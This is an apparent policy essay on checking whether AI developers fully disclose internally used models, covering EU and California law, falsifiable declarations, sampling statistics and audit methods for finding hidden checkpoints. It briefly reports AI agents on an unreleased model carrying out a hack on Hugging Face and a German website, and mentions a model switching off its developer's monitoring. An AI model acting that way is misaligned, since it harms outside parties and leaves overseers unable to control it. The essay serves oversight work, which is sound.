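Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concedes that in-house models are "not obviously" within the scope of the EU Act, but sets out four readings that could bring them within it. One relies on the phrase "putting into service", which applies to AI systems and includes a company's own use. A developer that gives its staff in the EU a coding agent arguably puts that agent into service. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, then links the system to the general-purpose model inside it. On this reading, the developer has the duties of a model provider even though it has sold nothing.

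Apollo Research argues that the Act's exemption for research, testing and development, in Article 2(8), applies only before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pre-training and post-training would be exempt, but the exemption would end when the company started using the result, internally or externally. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house use is out of scope. Andrš was responding to OpenAI's finding that a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

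The law firm Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same recital. It says a purely in-house model generally falls outside the Act unless it meets one of the Commission's two exceptions, which cover models that a product or service depends on and models that affect people's rights. A developer could also argue that its own AI research qualifies for the Act's exemption for systems built and used only for scientific research.

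Both sides would probably cover an unreleased model that decides which customers' accounts to suspend, because it affects people outside the company. They differ most over a model that only helps to build the next model, the case that worries many safety researchers. Weil's reading seems to fit the wording of the recital more naturally, while Apollo's better explains an exemption that ends with "put into service". Until the Court of Justice decides, a developer can defend leaving a model that only helps to build the next one out of its EU filings.

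A verifier can avoid much of this dispute by asking the developer to list every in-house model first, then mark those it considers exempt and give the reason. If the developer later loses the legal argument over an exemption, that model will already be on the list.

### Release, internal deployment or a fixed date

Lawmakers could also make duties begin when a company starts using a model internally. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for this change, because all the harm happened before any release could have triggered a report. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, with the safeguards against risky cyber activity switched off for the test.

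Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen. Developers are usually the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and if those models speed up research, the best internal system could move further ahead of anything the public can see. Requiring disclosure only at release also gives companies a reason to keep a model private, because they can avoid the work and scrutiny of disclosure by never releasing it.

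One argument against an internal trigger is that it would make safety reports worse. If staff cannot use a new model until its safety report is finished, the whole company will want the report quickly, and the people writing it will be under pressure to cut corners. Release deadlines already create this pressure. Moving the deadline earlier, to the first internal use, would leave even less time, and safety researchers would spend it on reports they might have written better a month later.

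It is also hard to define when internal deployment begins. An engineer may try a half-trained checkpoint for an afternoon, an automated test may then give it access to tools, and a research team may later use it every day while training continues. A rule that counts the engineer's afternoon would require constant filings, whereas one that requires "regular use" would let the developer decide what is regular. Companies would probably also resist filing, since each filing could reveal a future product.

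Fixed reporting dates avoid some of these problems. Under a quarterly rule, the developer declares everything it trained or used in the previous three months, whether or not it was released. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for most matters. They cite an argument from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that such reports reduce the incentive to rush. The authorities could still demand immediate notice of the few incidents that need a fast response.

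The weakness of periodic declarations is delay. The invented developer's full fleet could complete 15 runs at the 10^26 threshold in 90 days, so the developer might train, use and replace a model between two declarations. Meanwhile, the regulator would be relying on what it knew about earlier models. That is tolerable if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last and the safeguards have some margin, but much less so if AI begins to automate its own development.

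The fixed date still seems better for checking completeness. Everyone knows when the declaration is due, so a missing one is obvious, and nobody has to prove first that a trigger occurred. An early notice like the EU's could cover unusually large runs, whose disclosure cannot wait until the end of the quarter.

Some proposals would require part of this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but apparently not a model that switched off its own developer's monitoring, for which OpenAI proposed stronger protections. *Policy proposal would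 require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would have firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public allegation under the law, claiming that OpenAI had broken it with GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI disputes the claim. The Midas Project could make its case only because the model was public and OpenAI had published both the safeguard rule and its risk rating for the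 model.

California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on a missed SB 53 filing. The state wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

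In the complaint, the attorney general calls the attack one of "80 known incidents" and alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reported that, according to his office, the company had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, had engaged constructively with the attorney general and was being singled out over a problem that every major laboratory had found. These are claims in a lawsuit that has only just begun, but the state evidently did not think it could tell from four months of disclosures how many incidents there were.

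Experts disagree about how much checking SB 53 was meant to provide. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design and disclose their own practices and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

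Events in 2026 fit the second description better. OpenAI itself disclosed the July attack, but Reuters uncovered an earlier one, in which agents linked to the company hijacked a German website in May. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't be able to tell which developers filed nothing.

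European enforcement is newer still. In its first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated companies that had joined its voluntary code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met all their commitments. An omission during that year was therefore unlikely to lead to a penalty.

### Drafting a declaration that can be caught out

A regulator with the necessary powers, or an auditor with a contract, can ask for more than these laws prescribe. Suppose the invented developer offers this sentence:

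> We test our most capable models for dangerous capabilities and report significant results to the authorities.

No discovery could prove it false. If a verifier finds an untested model, the developer can reply that it was not among the most capable, and any unreported result can turn out not to have been significant. The sentence also gives no period, so a test next year would satisfy it. A testable version covers less ground and commits the company to much more (all the figures are invented):

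> Between 1 October and 31 December 2026, the companies in Annex A and their contractors carried out 23 training runs of more than 10^24 operations each. Annex B lists all 23, including runs that we stopped or discarded. Smaller runs used 4 × 10^25 operations in total. All this training took place at the sites and on the cloud accounts in Annex C, and we carried out no other training.

The most important words are "all 23" and "no other", because they make the declaration false if a 24th run is found, while a list headed "our training runs include" would still be true. The floor of 10^24 operations, which is 1% of the reporting threshold or about 83 minutes of the full fleet's time, keeps trivial jobs off the list. The declaration also gives a total for smaller runs, because 110 runs of 9.5 × 10^23 operations would together exceed the 10^26 threshold without any of them appearing in Annex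 B.

A declaration should specify dates as carefully as numbers. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. Their report could be accurate about those days and still miss how the trouble began. Each declaration should start where the previous one ended, and runs that cross the boundary should appear in both.

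Annexes A and C stop a developer from claiming that a subsidiary did the training, or that a rented cluster abroad was not one of "its" data centres. The text should include contractors because they may hold the only copy of the records. The annexes also help the verifier before any search begins, since a supplier's invoice for chips delivered to an unlisted address would contradict the declaration.

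A developer with nothing to report should write "none", because an empty incident file could also mean that nobody noticed an incident, managers decided it didn't qualify, or someone forgot to file it. For the invented developer, a better entry would be: "Incidents in which a model bypassed a security control: none. Events that staff logged as possible incidents and managers rejected: three, described in Annex D." The second sentence lets the verifier review the managers' decisions, which are the most likely reason for an awkward event to be missing.

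Even honest declarations will contain mistakes, so developers should be required to correct them. SB 53 allows a company to amend its first incident report when it learns more, but doesn't require it to. A stronger rule would require the company to correct any error within 15 days of discovering it, keep the original entry, and explain how the error was found. Under that rule, the misconfigured tests that Anthropic found in late July, months after they began, would have led to a correction in August. Regulators should treat prompt corrections leniently, because staff who expect to be punished for every correction have a reason to stop looking for errors.

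Finally, a named officer with authority over both research and computing should sign the declaration, and should list the people who were asked and the records they checked. Lawyers will want to add "to the best of my knowledge". This is reasonable for safety findings, which may sit in a log that nobody has read, but not for the list of sites, which the company can check against its own contracts. The request should also state the penalty for a false answer, because SB 53 penalises materially false statements about compliance, and a developer might argue that a list of sites is not a statement about compliance.

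Companies can fairly object that a complete list of data centres and unreleased models would be valuable to thieves and competitors. The annexes can remain confidential, as California's incident reports and internal-risk summaries do, while the developer publishes the signed statement and the totals. The verifier needs the full annexes, because it can then prove the declaration wrong with a single electricity bill from an unlisted building where training took place, or with one checkpoint whose parent run is missing from Annex B.

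## Planning the search: how much looking supports a negative conclusion

A verifier needs only one unlisted checkpoint to prove a declaration incomplete, but many searches will find nothing. There may have been nothing to find, or the search may have missed what was there. Vets have the same problem when a country claims that its cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence".

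### What a clean search is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that something is missing even though a search found nothing. It needs two numbers. One is p, the probability of an omission as the verifier judged it before searching. The other is d, the detection probability of the search. After a clean search, the probability of an omission is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p is 10%, so that 100 out of 1,000 similar developers left something out. A search with a 70% detection probability exposes 70 of them and misses 30. The verifier then has 930 clean results, and 30 of them (3.2%) are wrong.

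| Detection probability | Omissions missed | Clean results | Chance of an omission after a clean result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 9.1% |
| 70% | 30 | 930 | 3.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.55% |

A search that is unlikely to detect hidden items barely changes the verifier's opinion when it finds nothing, however many weeks it took. Finding nothing is therefore very little evidence of full disclosure until the verifier has estimated how likely the search was to detect an undisclosed item if one existed.

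The formula assumes that the search raises no false alarms. This is reasonable if the verifier follows up every apparent omission until they have confirmed or explained it, as vets do with positive tests.

Choosing p is harder because nobody has a record of how often AI developers leave things out. If the verifier has good reason for suspicion and sets p at 50%, a search with a 90% detection probability that finds nothing still leaves a 9.1% chance of an omission. That is no better than the result of the weakest search when p was 10%. Verifiers should probably show the result for several values of p and let readers choose.

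When a search finds nothing, the remaining probability of an omission can serve as p for the next search. Meletis and colleagues add that the calculation must allow for new infections in between. Suppose the 70% search leaves a 3.2% probability in the first quarter, and there is a 2% chance of a new omission in the second. The probability rises to 5.2% before the next search and falls to 1.6% if that search also finds nothing. This only works if the second search could find what the first one missed, so repeating the same keyword search on the same logs adds almost nothing.

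### Testing the search first

Nuclear inspectors can use simulation to estimate how likely they are to detect diverted material. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a model that uses typical inspection data, such as the number of items, the measurements made and their errors, to calculate this probability for different amounts of material.

With the developer's consent, an AI verifier could test its search by having someone outside the search team plant 20 realistic but fictitious incidents in a copy of the safety logs. If the team finds 14, the estimated probability of detecting one such incident is 70%, but with only 20 planted incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If the probability that an undisclosed incident exists was 10% before the search, finding none would lower it to between 1.3% and 5.7% across that interval.

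People also plant the kinds of incident they have in mind, and a real incident may be much harder to recognise, especially if someone has disguised it.

### How many checkpoints to review

Meletis and colleagues list four things to define before a search: what counts as a case, the population, the period and the "design prevalence", the level of infection the search should be able to detect. A good declaration already defines the first three. The verifier has to choose the fourth, which here means the smallest number of omissions the search should reliably detect.

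Suppose the invented developer declares that it put all 400 of its stored checkpoints through a safety review. The verifier draws some at random and checks whether the review took place. Let N be the number of checkpoints, D the number that the developer never reviewed, and n the number the verifier draws, without drawing any of them twice. The probability of drawing at least one of the D is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

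where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no unreviewed checkpoint. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution.

| Unreviewed checkpoints among 400 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 380 |
| 4 | 211 |
| 20 | 55 |

With only one unreviewed checkpoint, the formula reduces to n/N, so reading half the checkpoints gives a 50% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires reading 95% of them. With four unreviewed checkpoints, a sample of half would miss all four only about 6% of the time.

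The IAEA uses an approximation that needs only a pocket calculator:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where β is the acceptable chance of missing everything, here 0.05. For the invented developer, it gives 380, 211 and 56. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards, the approximation asks for at most three items more than the exact calculation.

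Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI verifiers because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. If a store holds 400 containers with half a kilogram of plutonium each, someone who wants 8 kilograms has to empty 16 of them, and inspectors who check a random sample of 69 have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is empty. An AI developer that wants to keep a dangerous model out of a safety review only has to leave out one file. The verifier therefore has to plan for a single missing item (D = 1) whenever one checkpoint could matter.

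A small random sample can be enough to detect a common problem, even in a large population. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a plan to check an island in Timor-Leste for African swine fever. By its calculation, 29 random samples from 5,000 pigs would be enough to detect the disease if at least 10% of the animals were infected. If only one pig were infected, the same chance of finding it would require testing 4,750 pigs, even with a perfect test.

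These sample sizes assume that the verifier recognises every unreviewed checkpoint it examines. The IAEA treats detection as requiring both selecting the right item and identifying what is wrong with it. If the verifier correctly identifies only 80% of unreviewed checkpoints, perhaps because some have convincing but empty review files, then examining all 400 checkpoints gives at most an 80% chance of finding the problem when only one is unreviewed. At the same 80% rate, the sample required when 20 are unreviewed rises from 55 to about 70.

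Whether a check identifies a defect also depends on how large the defect is. The IAEA distinguishes "gross" defects, where most or all of the declared material is missing, from "partial" defects, where some of it remains, and "bias" defects, where nearly all of it remains. It divides its sample between measurement methods suited to each. The AI equivalents might be a checkpoint that nobody tested, one that skipped half the tests, and one with a single altered score. A quick look at the file would reveal the first, but the verifier may have to rerun tests to find the last, and has the resources to do that for only part of the sample.

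Cost can help decide when to stop searching. Meletis and colleagues describe adding the cost of a search to the expected cost of a mistake, which is the chance of a miss multiplied by the damage it would cause. With a single unreviewed checkpoint, each extra file read adds the same 0.25 percentage points to the detection probability, so if the first file is worth reading, the last one is too. With 20 unreviewed checkpoints, most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen files.

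### The rule of three

Sometimes the verifier has no particular D in mind and wants to know how common omissions could be after a clean sample. If a random sample of n items contains no omissions, the 95% upper bound on their rate is roughly 3/n, because when omissions make up a share r of the items, the chance of finding none in n random draws is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n.

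Financial auditors use much the same arithmetic. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States. In one of its examples, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true error rate exceeds 5%. The rule of three gives the same 5% limit (3/60).

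A verifier who reads 60 of 400 checkpoint files and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the developer skipped fewer than about 20 (5%), but has little evidence that it skipped none. The number of undetected problems can be much larger in a big set of logs. If 3,000 random entries out of 10 million contain no unreported incident, the upper bound on the rate is one in 1,000, so up to 10,000 entries could still contain one.

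The rule requires random draws, an error rate that stays the same from one draw to the next, and a reviewer who recognises every error. A sample of last week's entries does not support reliable conclusions about the rest of the year, and 60 entries from the same faulty test are closer to one observation than to 60. The rule is also a good approximation only for samples of more than about 30.

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors testing a company's controls should ordinarily count items the company cannot produce as errors. Two or more errors in a sample of 60 may be too many to support a 5% limit. If the invented developer says that three of the 60 chosen checkpoints are corrupted, the verifier should therefore not replace them with three others and report no errors.

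### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

When a search finds omissions, the overlap between reviewers' findings can indicate how many remain undiscovered. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark and release some animals, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two reviewers separately search the invented developer's records for unreported safety incidents. The first finds 30 and the second finds 24, of which 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If that is also the first reviewer's success rate for all incidents, the 30 are 75% of the total, so the total is 40:

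30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different incidents, so about four are still missing.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted version, which adds one to each count before the calculation and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 39.8, and the usual 95% interval extends up to about 45. The Dutch study also assumes reliable matching. If the reviewers described three shared incidents differently and they were counted as six separate ones, the overlap would fall to 15 and the simple estimate would rise to 48.

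More seriously, both reviewers may miss the same incidents. Suppose there are 60 incidents, but staff discussed 20 of them only in private messages that neither reviewer could open. Of the other 40, one reviewer finds 30 and the other 24, with 18 in common. The estimate is still 40, and the reviewers can't tell from their lists that the other 20 exist.

If both could read everything but shared a habit, such as searching for the word "incident", the error would be smaller but in the same direction. They would find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, so the overlap would be large and the search would look thorough. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem in French hospital data. The doctors who code a patient's diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying the other registers, so a case in one source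 is more likely to be in the others, and the estimated total is too low.

The verifier can at least calculate how much this matters. In the example, the first reviewer alone found 12 incidents and the second alone found six. The number that both missed is

k × 12 × 6 / 18 = 4k,

where k is an odds ratio. It is the second reviewer's odds of finding an incident that the first found, divided by the odds of finding one that the first missed. If the reviewers are independent, k is 1.

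| k | Missed by both | Estimated total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 38 |
| 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 6 | 24 | 60 |

All four rows fit the reviewers' lists equally well. In the last row, the case with the private messages, the reviewers missed those 20 incidents and four others.

The verifier cannot tell from two reviewers' lists which value of k is right. A third reviewer helps, because the verifier can then compare how the first two performed on incidents that the third found. But the verifier still has to assume that the same pattern holds for incidents the third reviewer missed. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every such method needs an assumption that the data cannot test, because models that fit the observed lists identically can produce arbitrarily different totals.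 They recommend giving no estimate if nobody can justify the assumption. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) adds that the usual assumption becomes harder to interpret with more than three lists.

For a verifier, the estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two reviewers find 30 and 24 incidents but share only six, they have found 48 between them. The formula suggests a total of 120, so the search has clearly been poor. A large overlap is reassuring only if the reviewers used different records and methods. It would help to give one reviewer the test logs and the other the staff's bug reports, provided each incident had a similar chance of appearing in both.

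### Items that are not on the list

All the sampling formulas use N, the number of items in a population that the verifier can list. If the invented developer keeps a 401st checkpoint on an unlisted server, the verifier has no chance of drawing it and could read all 400 listed checkpoints without learning that it exists.

This can make a clean result look much stronger than it is. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of an omission, and that half of that chance concerns a checkpoint kept off the list. A search with a 95% chance of detecting an omission among listed items then has only a 47.5% chance of detecting an omission overall. After a clean result, the chance of an omission is 5.5%, ten times the 0.55% in the earlier table.

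The PCAOB standard likewise warns that a financial auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and should sample from a source that would include them. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can pick shipping documents and check whether each has a matching sale in the accounts. A verifier could similarly start from files on the storage system and look for each in the register of models.

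Deliberate concealment can undermine a random sample even when the list is complete. A random draw keeps the developer from predicting which files the verifier will choose, but the developer may still tamper with the evidence between the draw and the inspection. The IAEA's examples of concealment include falsifying records, obstructing inspectors, replacing missing items with dummies, and borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection. An AI developer with a week's notice could write a missing safety review or substitute a harmless checkpoint under the same name.

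### Choosing where and when to look

One response is to search first where an omission is most likely or would do the most harm. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item that is too risky to leave to sampling, and sample from the rest. Meletis and colleagues describe a similar approach, risk-based sampling, which concentrates tests on the animals most likely to be infected.

Suppose that 40 of the invented developer's 400 checkpoints are recent, highly capable models that staff can already use. The verifier has time for 100 files, and believes that a single unreviewed checkpoint has a 70% chance of being among those 40. It reads all 40 and draws the other 60 at random from the remaining 360. The detection probability is

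0.7 + 0.3 × 60/360 = 75%,

compared with 25% for 100 files drawn at random from the whole list.

If the verifier is wrong about which checkpoints are riskiest, and every checkpoint is equally likely to be the unreviewed one, the plan still has a 25% chance of finding it, the same as a purely random search. But a developer that knows the plan can keep the unreviewed checkpoint out of the 40, which lowers the detection probability to 60/360, or 17%. The verifier should therefore keep the selection criteria private, change them between searches and always include some random draws. It should also report the two parts separately, because a clean result for the 40 riskiest checkpoints does not give a 3/n bound for the others.

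Inspections work better when their timing is a surprise. The IAEA's 2001 glossary distinguishes unannounced inspections, which come without advance notice, from random inspections, which are held on randomly chosen dates. It also describes short-notice inspections on random dates, which the agency developed for plants that make uranium fuel.

Suppose the invented developer uses an undeclared model internally on 10% of days, and an inspector who arrived on one of those days would notice. Twelve unannounced visits on random days have a

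1 − 0.9^12 = 72%

chance of coinciding with at least one of them. Reaching 95% takes 29 visits, which is the same as the number of pigs because the calculation is almost identical. If the developer knew the dates in advance, it could simply stop using the model on those days, and even 29 visits might find nothing.

Companies would probably resist 29 surprise visits a year, but checking stored files would take fewer visits. The developer could first hand over the full list with a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. After receiving the list, the verifier would draw the sample and ask for those files and their review records within the hour. Swapping a checkpoint after that would change its fingerprint, and the developer would have very little time to invent a review. To protect the review records too, the developer should fingerprint them when it fingerprints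 the files.

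## Testing the list of models against the developer's own records

The verifier can compare the developer's list of checkpoints with records that the company made for other purposes, such as running its computers and paying its bills. Financial auditors do the same to find what a company has left out of its accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence, treats the claim that the accounts are complete as separate from the claim that the recorded assets and debts are real.

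### Where to start the search

An auditor cannot find omitted items by checking only the recorded ones, so the auditor has to choose carefully where to start. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 500* (2011), the New Zealand version of the international standard on audit evidence, calls this choice the "direction of testing". Suppose a company received goods in December, has not paid for them, and leaves the debt out of its year-end accounts to look healthier. The auditor can look for the debt in unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements or payments made after the year-end.

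The textbook *Audit Of Financial Statement Components* sets out steps for finding debts that a company has left off its books. The auditor picks some payments made after the year-end and finds out what each was for. If a January payment was for goods that arrived in December, the auditor looks for the debt in the December accounts. The auditor also obtains suppliers' statements of what the company owes them and investigates any differences. This works because a company usually still has to pay the supplier even if it hasn't recorded the debt.

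A hidden model is of little use unless somebody runs it. To run it, staff need a copy of the weights, chips, permission and an address to send requests to, and arranging these usually leaves records. The verifier starts from those records and checks whether each model in them appears in the declaration.

Checking from the declaration to the records still helps test whether the records are complete. If the developer's log of training jobs covers only 380 of the 400 declared checkpoints, it is missing 5% of the checkpoints the verifier already knows about, and it may well be missing a larger share of the undeclared ones. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors who use information produced by the company must test whether it is complete, or test the controls meant to keep it complete.

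Official lists can be far from complete even when nobody has much to hide. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site officially listed 47 of its 243 public models as retired, but the researchers found that the organisers had silently retired 205.

### Records that a model leaves behind

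Large AI companies usually allocate their chips with a job scheduler, software that queues work and assigns machines to it. Many also keep a model registry, an internal catalogue of models and their versions. A serving endpoint is the address where people or programs send requests to a running model.

| Record | What it can reveal | Who controls it | How it can be incomplete by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
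| Job scheduler entries | Who started a training job, when, and on how many chips | Infrastructure team | Old entries expire, and some teams have machines outside the scheduler |
| Weight storage | Which sets of weights exist, with their sizes and dates | Storage administrators | Staff delete weights to save space, or keep copies on other systems |
| Model registry | Names, versions and parent models | Research or product teams | Staff register only the models they expect to release |
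| Access permissions | Who could use a model, and from when | Security team | Permission for a whole folder covers any model that someone adds later |
| Internal serving endpoints | Which models staff and software could use | Engineering teams | An address can stay the same when someone changes the weights behind it |
| Test queues | Which checkpoints somebody thought worth testing | Evaluation team | Researchers run quick tests by hand |
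| Invoices | Rented chips, outside testers and data suppliers | Finance department, with copies at the suppliers | Bills give totals and may not name a model |
| Staff announcements | Code names, launch dates and withdrawals | Whoever wrote them | Small teams may announce nothing, and chat messages expire |

Storage is a good place to begin because a model's weights need so much of it. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, whatever their folder is called. A scan for anything above 50 gigabytes would find every model with more than 25 billion weights stored at that size. The scan should add up the files in each folder, since developers normally split a large model into many files.

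The registry is easier to read than the scheduler's logs, but a model can run without an entry in it. The verifier should also find out whether one record feeds another. If the registry draws its entries from the scheduler's logs, a job that never went through the scheduler will be missing from both, so their agreement is little evidence that the list is complete.

XRB warns that some electronic information cannot be retrieved after a certain period, so an auditor may have to ask the company to keep it. If the scheduler deletes its entries after 90 days, a verifier who comes once a year will see only the last 90 days of entries. The verifier should therefore ask the developer to preserve its logs when the period covered by the declaration begins.

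Invoices are useful because someone outside the company also holds a copy. The developer may still forward them as electronic files that it could have edited, so under the PCAOB standard, auditors are to test for such changes or test the controls against them. Asking the supplier directly is simpler. XRB notes that letters from outsiders can also provide evidence that something doesn't exist, such as a side agreement to a contract. A verifier could ask each large cloud company to confirm that the developer and its subsidiaries have no accounts beyond those in the declaration, but this would miss smaller suppliers that the verifier doesn't know about.

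Developers will worry about giving outsiders this much access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors see compute allocations and governance records, with part of the audit team reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The verifier can do most of the matching without the weights, using fingerprints, file sizes, dates and the names of the people responsible. However, the verifier should run the searches itself or watch someone run them, because a spreadsheet prepared by the developer may leave something out.

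### Building the list and explaining what is left over

Suppose a developer declares 400 stored checkpoints. The verifier scans the storage system and finds 431 sets of weights. Their fingerprints show that 22 are exact copies of others, which leaves 409. The verifier then checks a second source, the test queue, which lists two more checkpoints that staff tested and then deleted. This gives the verifier 411 different sets of weights to account for.

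Of these, 400 match the declaration and 11 do not. Six of the 11 are compressed copies of declared checkpoints. Engineers often store each weight with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which changes its fingerprint. The verifier can usually confirm that a model is a compressed copy by repeating the compression and comparing the results. Two others came from debugging jobs small enough that the developer and verifier had agreed to ignore them.

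The two deleted checkpoints do not belong on a list of stored checkpoints, but the runs that produced them belong on the list of training runs. The remaining set of weights is a fine-tuned model in a researcher's personal folder. The researcher says it was an abandoned experiment. This may well be true, but under XRB's standard, asking people is ordinarily not enough to establish that nothing is wrong, so the verifier should also look for the model's fingerprint in the access permissions and the endpoint logs.

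Software can do most of this matching. The PCAOB standard lists automated procedures as one case where auditors might examine every item instead of a sample. The sample sizes in the previous section therefore matter mainly for follow-up work done by hand.

Gaps in numbering can also point to undisclosed runs. Suppose the developer's software numbers large training runs as they start, and the declaration lists 23 runs for the last quarter of 2026, numbered from 118 to 141. That range should contain 24 runs. Someone may have cancelled the missing run before it began, or the database may have skipped a number, as some do when an attempt to create an entry fails. Either event will often leave a cancellation record or an error message from the same moment.

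Deleting the last entries in a numbered sequence leaves no gap, so the verifier can have the software register an empty run on the last day of the quarter. If that run gets number 145 and the declaration stops at 141, the verifier can ask about runs 142 to 144.

Runs near the end of the period need extra attention, just as auditors check January payments for unrecorded December expenses. If staff get access to a new model on 4 January 2027, the developer probably did some of the training in December, so the run should be in the declaration for that quarter. A January bill for chips rented in December is an equally good lead to an undeclared run. Developers have a motive to misdate runs, since recording a run's start a few days late could postpone its disclosure by three months.

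### Matching each deployment to a review

A listed model may have been used without prior review, so the verifier compares deployment events with approvals. A deployment event occurs whenever a group of people or programs, inside or outside the company, gains access to a set of weights. Replacing the weights behind an existing endpoint, removing a safety filter or giving the model new tools also counts as a new event.

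An event passes if the verifier can find an approval that

- has the same fingerprint as the deployed weights,
- covers the same filters, tools and group of users,
- carries a date before the event, and
- was still in force when the event took place.

Product names identify models less reliably than fingerprints do. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only one was still available by the same route under the same name, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

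Facchini also points out that a provider can change a model's safety filters or default settings without changing the model. A fingerprint of the weights would not reveal this, so the approval has to cover the settings too. Facchini recommends that every response carry a record of the model version that produced it, which would also make matching much easier inside companies.

Suppose the invented developer logged 60 deployment events in the last quarter, 48 internal and 12 external. These events involved 37 different sets of weights. One set was not among the 400 declared checkpoints. The verifier finds valid approvals for all but three of the events.

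| What the verifier finds | Likely explanation | Missing from the list of models? | Used without review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approval is for a checkpoint saved six days earlier in the same run | The team kept training after the review | No | Yes |
| The approval is for the right checkpoint but has a date two days after deployment | Someone filed the form late, or the review was late | No | Perhaps |
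| The weights are the fine-tuned model from the researcher's folder | Staff used an experiment that nobody had registered | Yes | Yes |

When a team deploys a later checkpoint than the one it tested, the extra training may have changed little, but six days of reinforcement learning on a large cluster could have given the model new abilities. Approval of the earlier checkpoint is no evidence either way, so the verifier should have the developer run the same tests on the deployed one. Even if the results are good, the company's procedure failed, because staff started using the model before anyone knew that.

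The late form may be only a clerical error. The PCAOB notes in its sampling standard that a payment with no evidence of the required approval may still have been properly authorised. To check, the verifier could ask for the minutes of the meeting where the reviewers made their decision, or for an email sent before the deployment. Without such a record, it should count the two days as use without review.

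The fine-tuned model is much more serious. If the endpoint log shows that 40 members of staff used it for three weeks, the researcher's explanation was wrong or out of date, and the developer's declaration was incomplete. The verifier still would not know whether anyone meant to hide the model. It could check whether the same team has other unregistered models, whether someone removed an entry from the registry, and what the 40 users were told about the model.

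A report that "5% of deployments failed the test" would hide these differences, since only one of the three events shows that a model was missing from the list. The 5% has no sampling error, because the verifier checked all 60 events, but it covers only logged events. If an engineer ran a copy of a model on a spare machine without an endpoint, that use will not be among the 60.

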